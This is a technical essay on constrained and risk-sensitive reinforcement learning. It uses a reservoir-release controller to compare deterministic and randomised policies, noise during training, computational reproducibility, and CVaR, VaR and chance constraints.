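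A polynomial running time can still be very long. With $A$ actions and rewards of at most $r_{\max}$, it grows as $H^7 S^5 A\, r_{\max}^3/\epsilon^3$. For one reservoir with 12 months, 100 storage levels, 20 releases, rewards of up to 100 and a tolerance of 1, this product is about $7 \times 10^{24}$. The linear program for the best random policy has 24,000 unknowns. The product is a worst-case bound, and McMahan describes some ways to speed up the calculation, but an operator would probably need a much coarser model.

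The resulting policy is deterministic only if the demand it carries forward from month to month counts as part of its input. It may release different amounts even when the storage is the same, so an investigator would need a record of the demand as well as the water level.

### Which constraints the scheme covers

McMahan's scheme works for limits on average cost, almost-sure constraints and anytime constraints. An anytime constraint requires the running total of costs to stay within the budget at every step of every possible run. When costs can be negative, this is stricter than an almost-sure limit on the final total, because a run can exceed the budget partway and still finish within it, just as a car can run out of fuel on the way, refuel and finish with fuel to spare.

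For all of these constraints, the planner can calculate a policy's cost backwards from the end, combining the costs of the possible next states one by one. It adds these costs, weighted by probability, when the constraint is on an average, and takes the largest when the constraint must hold almost surely.

A chance constraint on a running total does not fit this pattern. Suppose the probability of more than 10 flood days in a decade must not exceed 1 per cent. Whether one more flood day matters depends on how many there have already been, so the probability at one step is not a simple combination of an immediate cost and later probabilities. McMahan attributes this exclusion to the problem rather than the method, because earlier work had shown that even approximate solutions are computationally intractable in general. Finding a deterministic policy that satisfies a single chance constraint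 is NP-hard, and so is finding one that satisfies a combination of two constraints that the scheme can handle separately. A plant with one limit on average gate wear and another on the highest possible water level may therefore fall outside the scheme's scope.

McMahan's scheme still applies to a limit on the probability of ever draining the reservoir, because that limit becomes a limit on average cost when only the first draining is counted.

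### A learner that cannot settle

Planning with a known model also avoids the risk that a learning method never settles on a policy. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) shows in a very small example that an ordinary learning method may switch between two policies forever. The paper's goal is a policy that performs as well as possible in every state while keeping the probability of failure from that state below a threshold. If no action meets the threshold, the controller should take the least dangerous one. The policy must also be deterministic, to make the controller easier to explain.

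In the example, the controller chooses left or right and moves in the chosen direction with probability 70 per cent and in the opposite direction otherwise. Moving left leads straight to failure. Moving right leads to a second state, from which the controller reaches the goal with probability 30 per cent and otherwise returns to the start. Each move adds a penalty of 1, so going left reduces the total penalty by ending the episode sooner. The probability of failure must not exceed 85 per cent.

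| Policy the learner is following | Estimated failure probability if it goes left now | Estimated failure probability if it goes right now | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.82 | 0.59 | Always left |
| Always left | 0.89 | 0.73 | Always right |

While the learner always goes right, it estimates that going left would fail with probability 0.82, which appears to meet the limit, so it switches. The new policy fails with probability 0.89, so the learner switches back, and going left appears acceptable again. The 0.82 estimate is correct for going left once and then always right, but a deterministic policy that goes left at the start will go left every time it returns there. An operator could make the same mistake by treating a risky release as an exception when the rule will repeat it every time the reservoir is in the same condition.

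A random policy could settle between the two by going left about 82 per cent of the time, which gives a failure probability of exactly 0.85. Lee and colleagues make the constraints recursive so that the policy can settle without randomness. An action stays permitted only if it has passed every test so far, including the present one. Once going left fails the test at 0.89, the learner never permits it again, and the policy settles on going right.

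In the simple version, early estimates are often wrong and could permanently exclude good actions. Lee and colleagues therefore order the tests by time horizon instead of by training iteration. They first estimate the probability of failure within one step, which does not depend on the later policy. They then extend the horizon one step at a time and permit only actions that pass at every horizon. The permitted set can only shrink, and there are finitely many actions, so it eventually stops changing. The final set may exclude some actions that would have been safe.

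The test was a small grid with a cliff, in which half the moves went in the intended direction and the rest in a random one. The ordinary method ran for 50 iterations. For thresholds around 0.8, it often rated its policy as safe when the policy exceeded the limit, and its estimates did not converge. The recursive method, with 15 iterations and a horizon of 15 steps, had neither problem. The test used a known model and very high failure probabilities, so it demonstrates the mechanism but shows little about how the method would perform on a dam.

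### When a random decision lowers risk

So far, random choices have helped the operator earn more within a budget. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, ask whether they can also reduce risk. Their decision-maker wants to minimise a risk measure, a formula that turns the probabilities of all the outcomes into one number, and may use a randomising device that is independent of everything else.

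If the probabilities are known, whether randomising can help depends on the risk measure. It never helps if the risk of a mixture is always at least as high as that of its least risky component, a property Delage and colleagues call mixture-quasiconcavity. Average cost and CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, both have this property.

One way to check this for CVaR is to use the formula

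$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_s \Big\{ s + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - s,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

For a fixed $s$, the expression in braces is an average plus a constant, so its value for a mixture is the weighted average of its values for the components. Choosing the best $s$ for each component separately gives values at least as low as using one $s$ for both. The CVaR of the mixture is therefore at least the weighted average of the components' CVaRs, and so at least the smallest of them.

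Delage and colleagues give an example in which randomising increases tail risk. One option always loses 1. The other loses nothing with probability 75 per cent and loses 2 otherwise. For both, the average loss over the worst half of outcomes is 1. If a fair coin decides between them, the worst half consists of a loss of 2 with probability 12.5 per cent and a loss of 1 with probability 37.5 per cent, so the average rises to 1.25.

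Under some other popular risk measures, randomising can lower the measured risk. In one example, a manager chooses among five projects and penalises the squared shortfall below the average return. The best single project has a risk of −0.53, where lower is better. Tossing a coin to choose between two of the other projects gives −0.57, although their individual risks are −0.52 and −0.15. But once the coin has landed, the manager would do better to ignore it and pick the best single project.

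A deterministic policy can do worse than a randomized one when the probabilities are uncertain and the decision-maker prepares for the worst plausible ones. Delage and colleagues illustrate this with an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, draws a ball, and loses a dollar if the colours match or wins a dollar if they don't. Whichever colour the player names, the worst possible urn contains only that colour, so the worst-case expected result is a loss of one dollar. If the player chooses the colour by tossing a fair coin, the chance of a match is one half for every urn, and the expected result is zero.

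A dam operator might face a similar choice between two release schedules, one that floods the town if the snow melts early and one that floods it if the snow melts late. If nobody knows the odds of an early melt, the worst-case probability of a flood is 1 under either schedule, but 0.5 if the operator chooses between them by tossing a coin. The toss doesn't make either schedule safer, and once the coin has landed, the worst-case probability is 1 again.

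Delage and colleagues prove that for almost any risk measure based on the worst plausible probabilities, randomising helps in at least one problem. The proof requires discrete choices. The operator would not need to toss a coin if the two schedules could be combined so that the damage was always halfway between theirs. For convex risk measures, randomising over such a continuous range of options brings no benefit.

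Strict tail-risk measures also limit the benefit of randomising. If a flood counts as a loss of 1 and one of two schedules would cause it, the CVaR of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes is still 1 after a coin toss between them, because floods fill the whole tail. With $K$ schedules, exactly one of which would cause a flood, a random choice lowers the worst-case CVaR only if $K$ is more than 20. If the measure is the worst possible outcome, randomising never helps, because a flood remains possible however many schedules there are.

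All of these results concern a decision-maker who minimises risk, but under a constraint, every level of risk up to the limit is equally acceptable. Suppose the operator of the two-rule dam maximises income subject to a limit of 0.2 on the monthly CVaR, with $\alpha$ at 5 per cent. The cautious rule has a CVaR of 0, and full opening has a CVaR of 1. If the operator opens fully with a small probability $p$, the CVaR is $p/0.05$, so the limit allows $p$ to be as high as 1 per cent. At that maximum, the policy is the random one from before, which has an income of 60.4 and a 70 per cent chance of a draining in ten years.

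This is consistent with the theorem, because the mixture is riskier than the cautious rule. It earns more by using the permitted risk. If the operator can see the inflow, the band rule uses the same permitted risk without a random draw. With a limit of zero, $p$ would have to be zero too, whether the decision to open the gates depended on a random draw or on the inflow.

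## Training with noise and deploying without it

If a controller always releases 50 cubic metres a second at a given storage level, the data don't show what happens at 45 or 55, so a training algorithm can't tell which way to adjust the rule. Comparing days with different storage levels can't separate the effect of the release from the effect of storage, because the two change together. Training therefore needs some variation in the actions, even if the controller will have none in service.

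Designers who want a deterministic policy can train one directly and get the variation from another source, or train a noisy policy and switch off the noise after training.

### Learning a deterministic policy directly

The direct methods estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. If the policy is $a = \mu_\theta(s)$, with parameters $\theta$, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction

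$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\, \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\Big].$$

The slope $\nabla_a Q$ indicates whether a slightly larger release would be better, and $\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta$ converts that into a change in the parameters. Together they give the deterministic policy gradient, which Montenegro and colleagues (2025) trace to Silver and colleagues (2014). Estimating the slope requires data on nearby releases, so these methods usually collect their data with a different, noisier policy. Montenegro and colleagues point out that this makes the methods hard to analyse, and that the known convergence guarantees are local and need restrictive assumptions.

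Rozada and colleagues add a cost limit. Their method, Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual (D-PGPD), alternates between the policy and a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the weight on cost. In each state, the new action is

$$\mu_{t+1}(s) = \arg\max_a \Big[ A_t(s,a) - \frac{1}{2\eta}\,\|a-\mu_t(s)\|^2 \Big].$$

Here $A_t(s,a)$ is the advantage, which measures how much better action $a$ is than the present policy's action once the algorithm has counted costs at their current weight. The other term penalises large changes, and $\eta$ sets the step size. If the present release is 50, each extra unit appears to add 2 to the value, and $\eta$ is 1, the new release is 52. With the constraint written as a limit $b$ on the expected cost $J_c$, the multiplier follows

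$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,\big(J_c(\mu_t) - b - \tau\lambda_t\big),$$

and the algorithm keeps it between zero and a fixed maximum. The multiplier rises when the policy exceeds its budget. The small term $\tau\lambda_t$ pulls it back towards zero, and a matching penalty on large actions, built into $A_t$, steadies the policy. These terms damp the oscillation in which policy and multiplier keep overshooting each other.

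The proof of convergence requires the value of an action, after an adjustment for the penalty on large actions, to be concave in the action, which rules out a second peak. Systems with linear dynamics and quadratic penalties satisfy this condition, but a dam might not if releases of 10 and 50 are both good and 30 is bad. A strong enough penalty can remove the second peak, but the final policy may then fall short of the best one by an amount that grows with the penalty.

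D-PGPD adds no noise to its policy. When the plant's equations are unknown, Rozada and colleagues estimate the action values in a simulator. Each run starts from a state and action drawn from a preselected distribution, then follows the deterministic policy. The random starting points restore some of the variation in actions that a noisy policy would provide. This is easy in a simulator, but operators cannot set a real reservoir to an arbitrary level and try an arbitrary release.

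The method also requires a lot of computation. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best result, the version with a known model needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-6}$ iterations, while the sampled version needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-18}$ simulated runs. Halving the permitted error therefore multiplies the number of simulated runs by about 262,000. Rozada and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves room for improvement.

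Their experiments were more encouraging than the bound. In one, an agent had to reach the centre of a plane while limiting its speed. In the other, the controller had to bring a moving fluid to rest with a limited total amount of control. They compared D-PGPD with PGDual, an earlier method that also uses a multiplier, over 40,000 iterations in the navigation task and 10,000 in the fluid task. The two methods earned similar average rewards. D-PGPD's oscillations died down and it settled on a policy within the limit, while PGDual kept oscillating and violated the constraint. Both tasks had simulated random disturbances, so the results don't show how D-PGPD would perform in a plant that varies little.

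### Learning a noisy policy first

The method of Montenegro and colleagues, C-PG, keeps the noise during training. It starts from a deterministic rule $\mu_\theta$ and adds noise with an average of zero, either to each action or to the parameters at the start of each run. Let $J_0$ be the expected loss of reward, $J_1$ the expected cost and $b$ the budget, all measured with the noise on. With one constraint, the training objective is

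$$\mathcal{L}_\omega(\theta,\lambda) = J_0(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(J_1(\theta) - b\big) - \frac{\omega}{2}\lambda^2.$$

The algorithm lowers this objective by changing the policy, then raises it by changing the multiplier:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \zeta_\theta\, \widehat{\nabla}_\theta \mathcal{L}_\omega(\theta_k,\lambda_k),$$

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \zeta_\lambda\,\big(\widehat{J}_1(\theta_{k+1}) - b - \omega\lambda_k\big).$$

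The hats mark estimates from simulated runs, and $\zeta_\theta$ and $\zeta_\lambda$ are step sizes. After each update, the algorithm moves $\theta$ and $\lambda$ back into their permitted ranges if they fall outside them. Suppose the budget is 2 flood days a year, a batch of simulated years averages 5, and $\zeta_\lambda$ is 0.1. Ignoring the small $\omega$ term, the multiplier rises by 0.3, and the next policy update gives more weight to flooding. If there are several constraints, each has its own multiplier.

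The algorithm estimates the gradient from the effects of the noise. If there were fewer floods in the years when the noise happened to raise the spring release, the algorithm shifts the rule towards higher spring releases. It compares individual decisions and their consequences when the noise is added to actions, and whole years under slightly different rules when the noise is added to parameters.

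The $\omega$ term makes the final policy settle, but it also biases the result. The multiplier stops changing when the excess cost equals $\omega\lambda$, so the policy ends over budget whenever the multiplier is above zero. In the two-rule dam, the multiplier is 40 and the budget is 0.01 drainings a month. With an $\omega$ of 0.0001, training would settle at 0.014, which would raise the chance of at least one draining in ten years from 70 to 82 per cent. Montenegro and colleagues suggest compensating by training against a stricter budget, which here would be 0.006.

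### Conditions for convergence

The most demanding condition is gradient domination. It requires that, at any fixed multiplier,

$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_0\|^{\psi} \ge \alpha\,\big(\mathcal{L}_0 - \min \mathcal{L}_0\big) - \beta,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the objective without the $\omega$ term, $\psi$ lies between 1 and 2, $\alpha$ is positive and $\beta$ is an error allowance. If the gradient is nearly zero, the policy must be nearly as good as any other that the parameters can express, up to that allowance. Training can't then get stuck on a poor policy that small changes don't improve. The condition holds for some simple policies that store separate numbers for every state. For a large neural network it is an assumption that an engineer can rarely check.

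The proof also requires costs that respond smoothly to the parameters, gradient estimates with bounded variance, and a saddle point, which is a pair of policy and multiplier where neither update can improve its side of the objective. Montenegro and colleagues must assume a saddle point for both the noiseless and the noisy problem, because neither implies the other. In the two-rule dam, for example, if the operator can't see the inflow, the random problem has a saddle point at a multiplier of 40, but the deterministic one has none because of its duality gap.

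### How much changes when the noise stops

During training, the algorithm measures the costs of the noisy policy. In service, the plant incurs the costs of the noiseless one. For each cost, Montenegro and colleagues bound the difference by

$$|J_{\text{noiseless}} - J_{\text{noisy}}| \le L\,\sigma\sqrt{d},$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise, $d$ is the number of quantities that receive it, and $L$ limits how fast the expected cost can change with them. For a dam with one gate, noise of 3 cubic metres a second and at most 0.2 extra flood days a year per unit of noise, the difference is at most 0.6 days. A policy that averaged exactly 2 flood days in training could average 2.6 in service, so a cautious designer would train it to stay below 1.4.

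The difference can be positive or negative. Suppose the meadows flood whenever the release exceeds 50, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3. Under a rule centred on 49, the meadows flood on 37 per cent of days in training and never in service, while under a rule centred on 51 they flood on 63 per cent of days in training and every day in service. The cost jumps at 50, so no finite $L$ exists. If the flooding threshold instead varied evenly between 30 and 70 with the flow from a tributary, the meadows would flood on about 52.5 per cent of days under the rule centred on 51, with or without the noise.

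The choice between action noise and parameter noise affects $d$ and $L$. A dam with one gate has one action, but the neural network controlling it may have 10,000 parameters, which makes $\sqrt{d}$ equal to 100 under parameter noise. Under action noise, $L$ grows with the length of the run because noise enters at every step. Action noise therefore suits plants with few controls and short runs, while parameter noise suits simple rules that run for a long time.

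Reducing the noise narrows the gap but makes learning harder. The bound on the variance of the gradient estimate is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, so with half the noise, the algorithm needs about four times as many simulated runs for the same precision. Montenegro and colleagues concede that the very low noise their theory recommends may be impractical.

They calculate that if both $\omega$ and $\sigma$ shrink in proportion to the target error $\epsilon$, C-PG needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-8}$ samples when $\psi$ is 1 and $\epsilon^{-6}$ when $\psi$ is 2, ignoring a logarithmic factor. This looks far better than the $\epsilon^{-18}$ of D-PGPD, but the two results rest on different assumptions.

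The comparison is also too favorable to C-PG because the guarantee for the noiseless policy includes a term proportional to $\sigma$ times the largest permitted multiplier, which grows as $1/\omega$. When $\sigma$ and $\omega$ shrink in proportion, this term stays constant, and the guarantee that Montenegro and colleagues state does contain an unspecified constant. Shrinking the noise as $\epsilon^2$ would make the term vanish, but by their formula the number of samples would then grow as $\epsilon^{-10}$ when $\psi$ is 1. If the multiplier stays well below its maximum, the actual gap could be much smaller than the bound.

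Montenegro and colleagues compared the action-noise version of C-PG with two earlier methods, NPG-PD and RPG-PD, on a small grid with walls. Each run lasted 100 steps, the policy had 196 parameters, and the average cost had to stay below 0.2. Each method trained for 3,000 iterations, with 10 runs per iteration. C-PG reached the objective with fewer total runs because NPG-PD needs more than 196 extra runs per iteration to estimate a value for every state and state-action pair. The experiment tests C-PG as a learning method but not the removal of noise, since the policies chose randomly among discrete moves.

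They tracked the rewards and costs of both the noisy and noiseless policies throughout training on constrained control tasks, and they report that the method was effective, particularly when deployed without noise. Evaluating the noiseless policy separately is good practice for any plant because it replaces a loose theoretical bound with a measurement, at least for the conditions the simulator covers.

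### When the average action is a bad one

Engineers usually remove the noise by using the centre of the policy's distribution. This works badly if the policy has learned two separate good actions. Suppose a dam's turbine runs well at a release of 10 or 50 but vibrates dangerously at 30, and the policy chooses 10 or 50 with equal probability. The mean is 30, so a controller that uses the mean will always release 30, which the policy never tried in training.

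The bound of Montenegro and colleagues still holds if the costs change smoothly enough, but it isn't much help here. This policy has noise of plus or minus 20 around its centre of 30, so $\sigma$ is 20 and the bound permits a large difference. A Gaussian policy partly avoids the problem because it has only one peak and its mean is also its most likely action, but more flexible policies can have several peaks.

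Taking the most likely action instead would avoid releasing 30, but it can break the budget. If the policy releases 50 with probability 51 per cent and 10 otherwise, its average release is 30.4, and always taking the more likely action raises that to 50. Similarly, if a mixture policy balances two rules to meet a limit, always using the more likely rule can break the limit. The designer therefore has to solve the problem again for deterministic policies.

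### A safer random policy

Some evidence suggests that a deterministic output can be less safe than a random one. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained controllers entirely from recorded runs, without letting them try new actions. Their controller is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The controller receives recent states and actions, the reward still to earn and the cost it may still incur, and it outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next action. On five simulated robot tasks, they compared this controller with a version that outputs a single action. Costs are scaled so that 1 equals the controller's limit, and rewards so that 100 matches the best recorded run.

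| Task | Cost, random output | Cost, deterministic output | Reward, random output | Reward, deterministic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 0.83 | 1.42 | 89.8 | 94.2 |
| Car-Circle | 0.85 | 1.43 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| Car-Run | 0.45 | 17.53 | 99.0 | 101.5 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.88 | 1.00 | 73.0 | 76.4 |
| Drone-Run | 0.58 | 1.36 | 63.6 | 68.4 |
| Average | 0.72 | 4.55 | 83.0 | 86.0 |

Most of the difference in the average comes from Car-Run. Without that task, the averages are 0.79 and 1.30, so the deterministic version still exceeds the limit, but by much less. It also earned a higher reward in four of the five tasks, so part of the difference may come from accepting more cost in exchange for reward. Since the controller takes its permitted cost as an input, an operator might correct the smaller excesses by entering a lower limit.

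Liu and colleagues conjecture that the deterministic policy repeats its mistakes. In their example, three actions have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and costs of 0, 0 and 10. The recorded data include only the first two actions. From these data, the learner correctly estimates that the third action has the highest reward, but wrongly estimates that it is safe. A deterministic policy then takes the third action every time, at an average cost of 10, whereas a policy that chooses actions with probability proportional to reward takes it half the time, at an average cost of 5.

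The Car-Run result fits this explanation. The deterministic version earned more than any recorded run, so it must have behaved in ways that the data didn't cover. An older design with a deterministic output did the same, with a reward of 100.7 and a cost of 11.83. But the experiment didn't isolate the cause. Each result averages 20 episodes from each of three training runs, and Liu and colleagues left a theoretical analysis to future work. They also removed the random output as a component of the design, which differs from training with noise and then switching it off.

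Even if the conjecture is right, it supports randomness mainly where harm adds up gradually. If the misjudged action is to open the dam fully, a policy that takes it half the time delays the disaster by only a decision or two, and has a 99.9 per cent chance of causing it within ten such decisions. Restricting the controller to actions that the data cover would address the cause, as would ruling out full opening.

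### Hidden state, opponents and uninformative logs

A random policy can also help when the controller can't observe something important. Suppose a dam has two outlets, one of which is blocked, and the controller can detect only that the water is too high. A fixed rule that always opens the left outlet in response will fail indefinitely if that outlet is blocked. Choosing at random each hour has about a 97 per cent chance of finding the open outlet within five hours. But a controller that remembers its last attempt can alternate between the outlets and find the open one within two hours. A sensor or some memory is usually a better remedy for hidden state than randomness.

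The presence of an opponent is a stronger reason to randomise. If a guard can inspect only one of two gates each night and always inspects the same one, a saboteur who has watched for a week will choose the other. A guard who chooses by coin toss will catch the saboteur half the time. The benefit resembles that of randomising when probabilities are uncertain, except that here the opponent actually responds to the policy.

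The argument for unpredictability applies more to the guard's schedule than to water releases. An attacker who can falsify a level sensor may be able to trigger a large release, and adding noise to the release offers little protection. The operator needs a second sensor and a limit on the release. Where unpredictability helps, the operator can generate the schedule with a seeded random number generator and keep the seed secret.

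The loss that operators are most likely to notice is in the records. Suppose they want to know whether releasing 40 instead of 50 at a certain storage level would reduce erosion. If the old controller released 40 on 5 per cent of 1,000 similar days, they have about 50 days to compare. If it always released 50, they have none. The standard statistical correction gives each recorded day the weight

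$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

and it fails when the old policy gave the new action a probability of zero.

Randomness in the logs helps less with long-term effects. The old controller had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of choosing 40 on seven given days in a row, so to learn what a whole week at 40 would do, the operators would need a simulator or a planned trial whether or not the controller was random. A planned trial can also provide variation without leaving the controller random all the time. An engineer might choose a few weeks and randomly assign each week one of two releases that are both known to be safe.

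### Fixed weights and repeatable outputs

Switching off sampling makes a policy deterministic as a mathematical function, but the computer that runs it may still give slightly different outputs for the same input, even with the same network weights.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Rounding errors in a neural network are usually far smaller, but each output depends on many thousands of rounded sums.

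A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and computes them in parallel. The split can depend on the chip, the software version and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). In some programs, the order in which the parts are added also depends on which finishes first. A controller that shares a server with other users may therefore get a slightly different result when the server is busy, even if its own input is the same.

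A language model, for example, can produce different text from the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) instead of sampling at random. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may diverge.

For a dam, the effect of rounding depends on whether the release rule is smooth or contains a jump. If the release changes smoothly with the water level, a rounding difference might turn 50 into 50.00001, a change far smaller than the precision of the gates. Under the band rule, which opens the gates fully only in a narrow range of inflows, a difference in the last digit can determine whether they open. Exploration noise, unlike rounding, can produce a large release even from a smooth rule.

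Engineers can reduce the variation by running the controller on its own hardware, with a fixed software version, a fixed batch size and a fixed order of addition. Integer arithmetic gives the same sum in any order as long as the numbers stay within range. Rounding the final release to the nearest whole unit removes most small differences, but not those that straddle a rounding boundary. An investigator reconstructing an accident therefore needs a record of the command the controller sent to the gates, as well as the inputs and the weights.

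## Measuring the worst outcomes

A deterministic dam controller can still have disastrous years because rainfall varies. To guard against those years, the designer has to choose which statistic of yearly flooding to limit. Suppose a simulator runs a dam for ten years under one policy, and the yearly numbers of flood days, from lowest to highest, are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 5 and 12. For simplicity, treat these as ten equally likely outcomes for any year.

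The policy averages 2 flood days, so it just meets a limit of 2 on the average. A chance constraint limits how often bad years happen. If it requires the probability of more than 10 flood days to be at most 5 per cent, this policy fails, because its probability is 10 per cent. For a catastrophe, the most relevant version is the joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in a run. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations, including this one.

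Value at risk (VaR) is the lowest level that the cost exceeds with probability at most α, where the designer chooses α. With α at 25 per cent, the VaR here is 2 flood days, because 20 per cent of years have more than 2 and 30 per cent have more than 1. Requiring the VaR to be at most $d$ is the same as requiring the probability of a cost above $d$ to be at most α, so a VaR limit is a chance constraint expressed as a limit on cost instead of probability.

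VaR does not depend on how bad the worst years are. If the worst year had 60 flood days instead of 12, the VaR would still be 2. CVaR would change, because it averages the worst fraction α of outcomes. The worst 25 per cent of ten years is two and a half years, so the CVaR is (12 + 5 + ½ × 2)/2.5, or 7.2. With 60 flood days in the worst year, it would be 26.4. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) claim this ability to measure dangers beyond VaR as one of CVaR's advantages.

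*Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), an earlier paper by the same two authors, gives the CVaR formula used to show why randomising doesn't lower CVaR. The formula minimises $s + \mathbb{E}[\max(C - s, 0)]/\alpha$ over all cost levels $s$, so it doesn't require sorting the outcomes.

For the ten years, $s = 0$ gives 8, $s = 1$ gives 7.4, $s = 2$ gives 7.2 and $s = 5$ gives 7.8. The minimum is at 2, which is also the VaR, so one calculation finds both. CVaR is never lower than VaR, so a policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the same limit on VaR. (Many papers state the confidence level, $1-\alpha$, and call that α. Their 0.999 is 0.001 here.)

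This policy would fail an almost-sure limit of 10 flood days a year, because one possible year has 12. It would also fail an anytime limit of 10, since the two limits are equivalent when costs are never negative. Whether a policy meets either limit depends heavily on the simulator. If the simulator includes a storm that floods the town however the gates are set, no policy can meet an almost-sure limit of zero, but meeting that limit does not show that the town is safe from such storms if the simulator leaves them out.

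### What each limit permits

Suppose a catastrophe costs $L$ and has probability $p$, and every other outcome costs nothing. If $p$ is at least α, the catastrophe fills the whole of the worst fraction, and the CVaR is $L$. If $p$ is smaller, the catastrophe fills only a share $p/\alpha$ of it, and the rest costs nothing. Therefore

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = L \cdot \min\!\Big(1, \frac{p}{\alpha}\Big).$$

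The formula with $s$ gives the same answer. For $s$ between 0 and $L$, it minimises $s + p(L-s)/\alpha$, which is linear in $s$. This expression rises with $s$ if $p$ is below α, so the minimum is at $s = 0$, and falls if $p$ is above α, so the minimum is at $s = L$.

For a catastrophe with loss $L$, a CVaR limit $d$ below $L$ permits any probability up to $\alpha d/L$. If the reservoir has a 1 per cent chance of draining, with a loss of 1, and α is 10 per cent, the CVaR is 0.1, so a limit $d$ of 0.1 still permits that risk. The table compares the CVaR limit with the other limits for the same catastrophe, using the same values of $d$ and α.

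| Limit | Condition | Highest permitted probability of the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$ | 10% |
| Value at risk | $\text{VaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$ | 10% |
| CVaR | $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$ | 1% |
| Chance constraint | $P(C > d) \le \delta$ | whatever $\delta$ the designer sets |
| Almost-sure or anytime | no possible cost above $d$ | 0 |

For this kind of catastrophe, a CVaR limit is an average limit that is stricter by a factor of $1/\alpha$. The designer can lower the permitted probability of the catastrophe further by choosing a smaller $\alpha$, a lower $d$ or a higher $L$, but only $d = 0$ brings it to zero. If other outcomes also cause losses, they use up part of the limit and the permitted probability is lower.

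Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, use the common definition of CVaR as the average cost given that the cost is at least the VaR. This shortcut is correct when costs vary continuously, but it is dangerous here because it understates the risk. In the draining example, the VaR is 0 and every outcome costs at least 0, so the shortcut gives the plain average of 0.01 instead of 0.1. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (2002) gives the general definition, which is a weighted average of the VaR and the mean loss beyond it. In this example, the VaR of 0 has a weight of 90 per cent and the loss of 1 has a weight of 10 per cent.

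Designers who want a chance constraint over a whole run often limit the expected number of failures instead, because that limit is easier to use in training. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the two are not equivalent, even when the limit on expected failures is strict enough to guarantee the chance constraint.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, argue for using the chance constraint directly, since the average limit can reject policies that are safe enough. They also derive an upper bound on the reward lost by using the average limit instead. In the two-rule dam, a 1 per cent chance constraint over ten years allows an income of 7,248, while an average limit of 0.01 expected drainings allows 7,200.4. The difference, 47.6, equals their upper bound. But almost all of this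 extra income comes from opening fully after the dam has drained, so the stricter average limit is better in this case.

### Keeping a running total

A limit on a whole run, like the utility of single runs, requires the state to include some history. For example, if a dam must never cause more than two flood days in a year, the state must include the number of flood days so far that year.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, add the remaining damage budget to the state. For each action $a$ in state $s$, they then calculate the smallest budget $k$ with which the controller can still avoid exceeding the limit:

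$$k(s,a) = \max_{s'} \Big[ D(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k(s',a') \Big].$$

The maximum covers every next state with positive probability, and $D$ is 1 if the step might cause damage and 0 otherwise. A release needs a budget of 2 if it might flood the meadows tomorrow and leave the reservoir so full that another flood day is unavoidable. After one flood day, the controller may no longer choose that release.

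Hard limits of this kind also remove the need for random choices. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for any random policy that meets an anytime constraint, some deterministic policy also meets it and earns at least as much reward. The constraint allows no exceptions, so every action the random policy might draw must be safe, and the controller can always take the most rewarding one. The deterministic policy must take the running cost as an input. They also show that a slight change in a cost or budget can greatly reduce the best achievable reward, because an action that barely fit the budget no longer does.

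CVaR needs a similar addition because the term $\max(C-s, 0)$ applies to the total cost and doesn't split into separate steps. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) identifies this nonlinearity as the obstacle. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) describes a solution that Bäuerle and Ott found in 2011. They fix $s$ and add the accumulated cost to the state. The planner works backwards as usual to minimise the expected excess over $s$, then searches for the best $s$.

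Suppose $s$ is 10 flood days and the operator has a final choice between two releases. The first floods the meadows for exactly 2 days. The second has a 20 per cent chance of flooding them for 8 days and otherwise does not flood them.

| Flood days so far | Expected final excess over 10, first release | Expected final excess over 10, second release | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | either |
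| 9 | 1 | 1.4 | first |
| 12 | 4 | 3.6 | second |

The right choice depends on the year's total so far, even when the water level is the same. The table also shows that CVaR, oddly, makes the controller cautious about variation only in a middle range of totals. When the total is well below $s$, the controller has no reason to avoid flood days, and when it is above $s$, the controller minimises the plain average.

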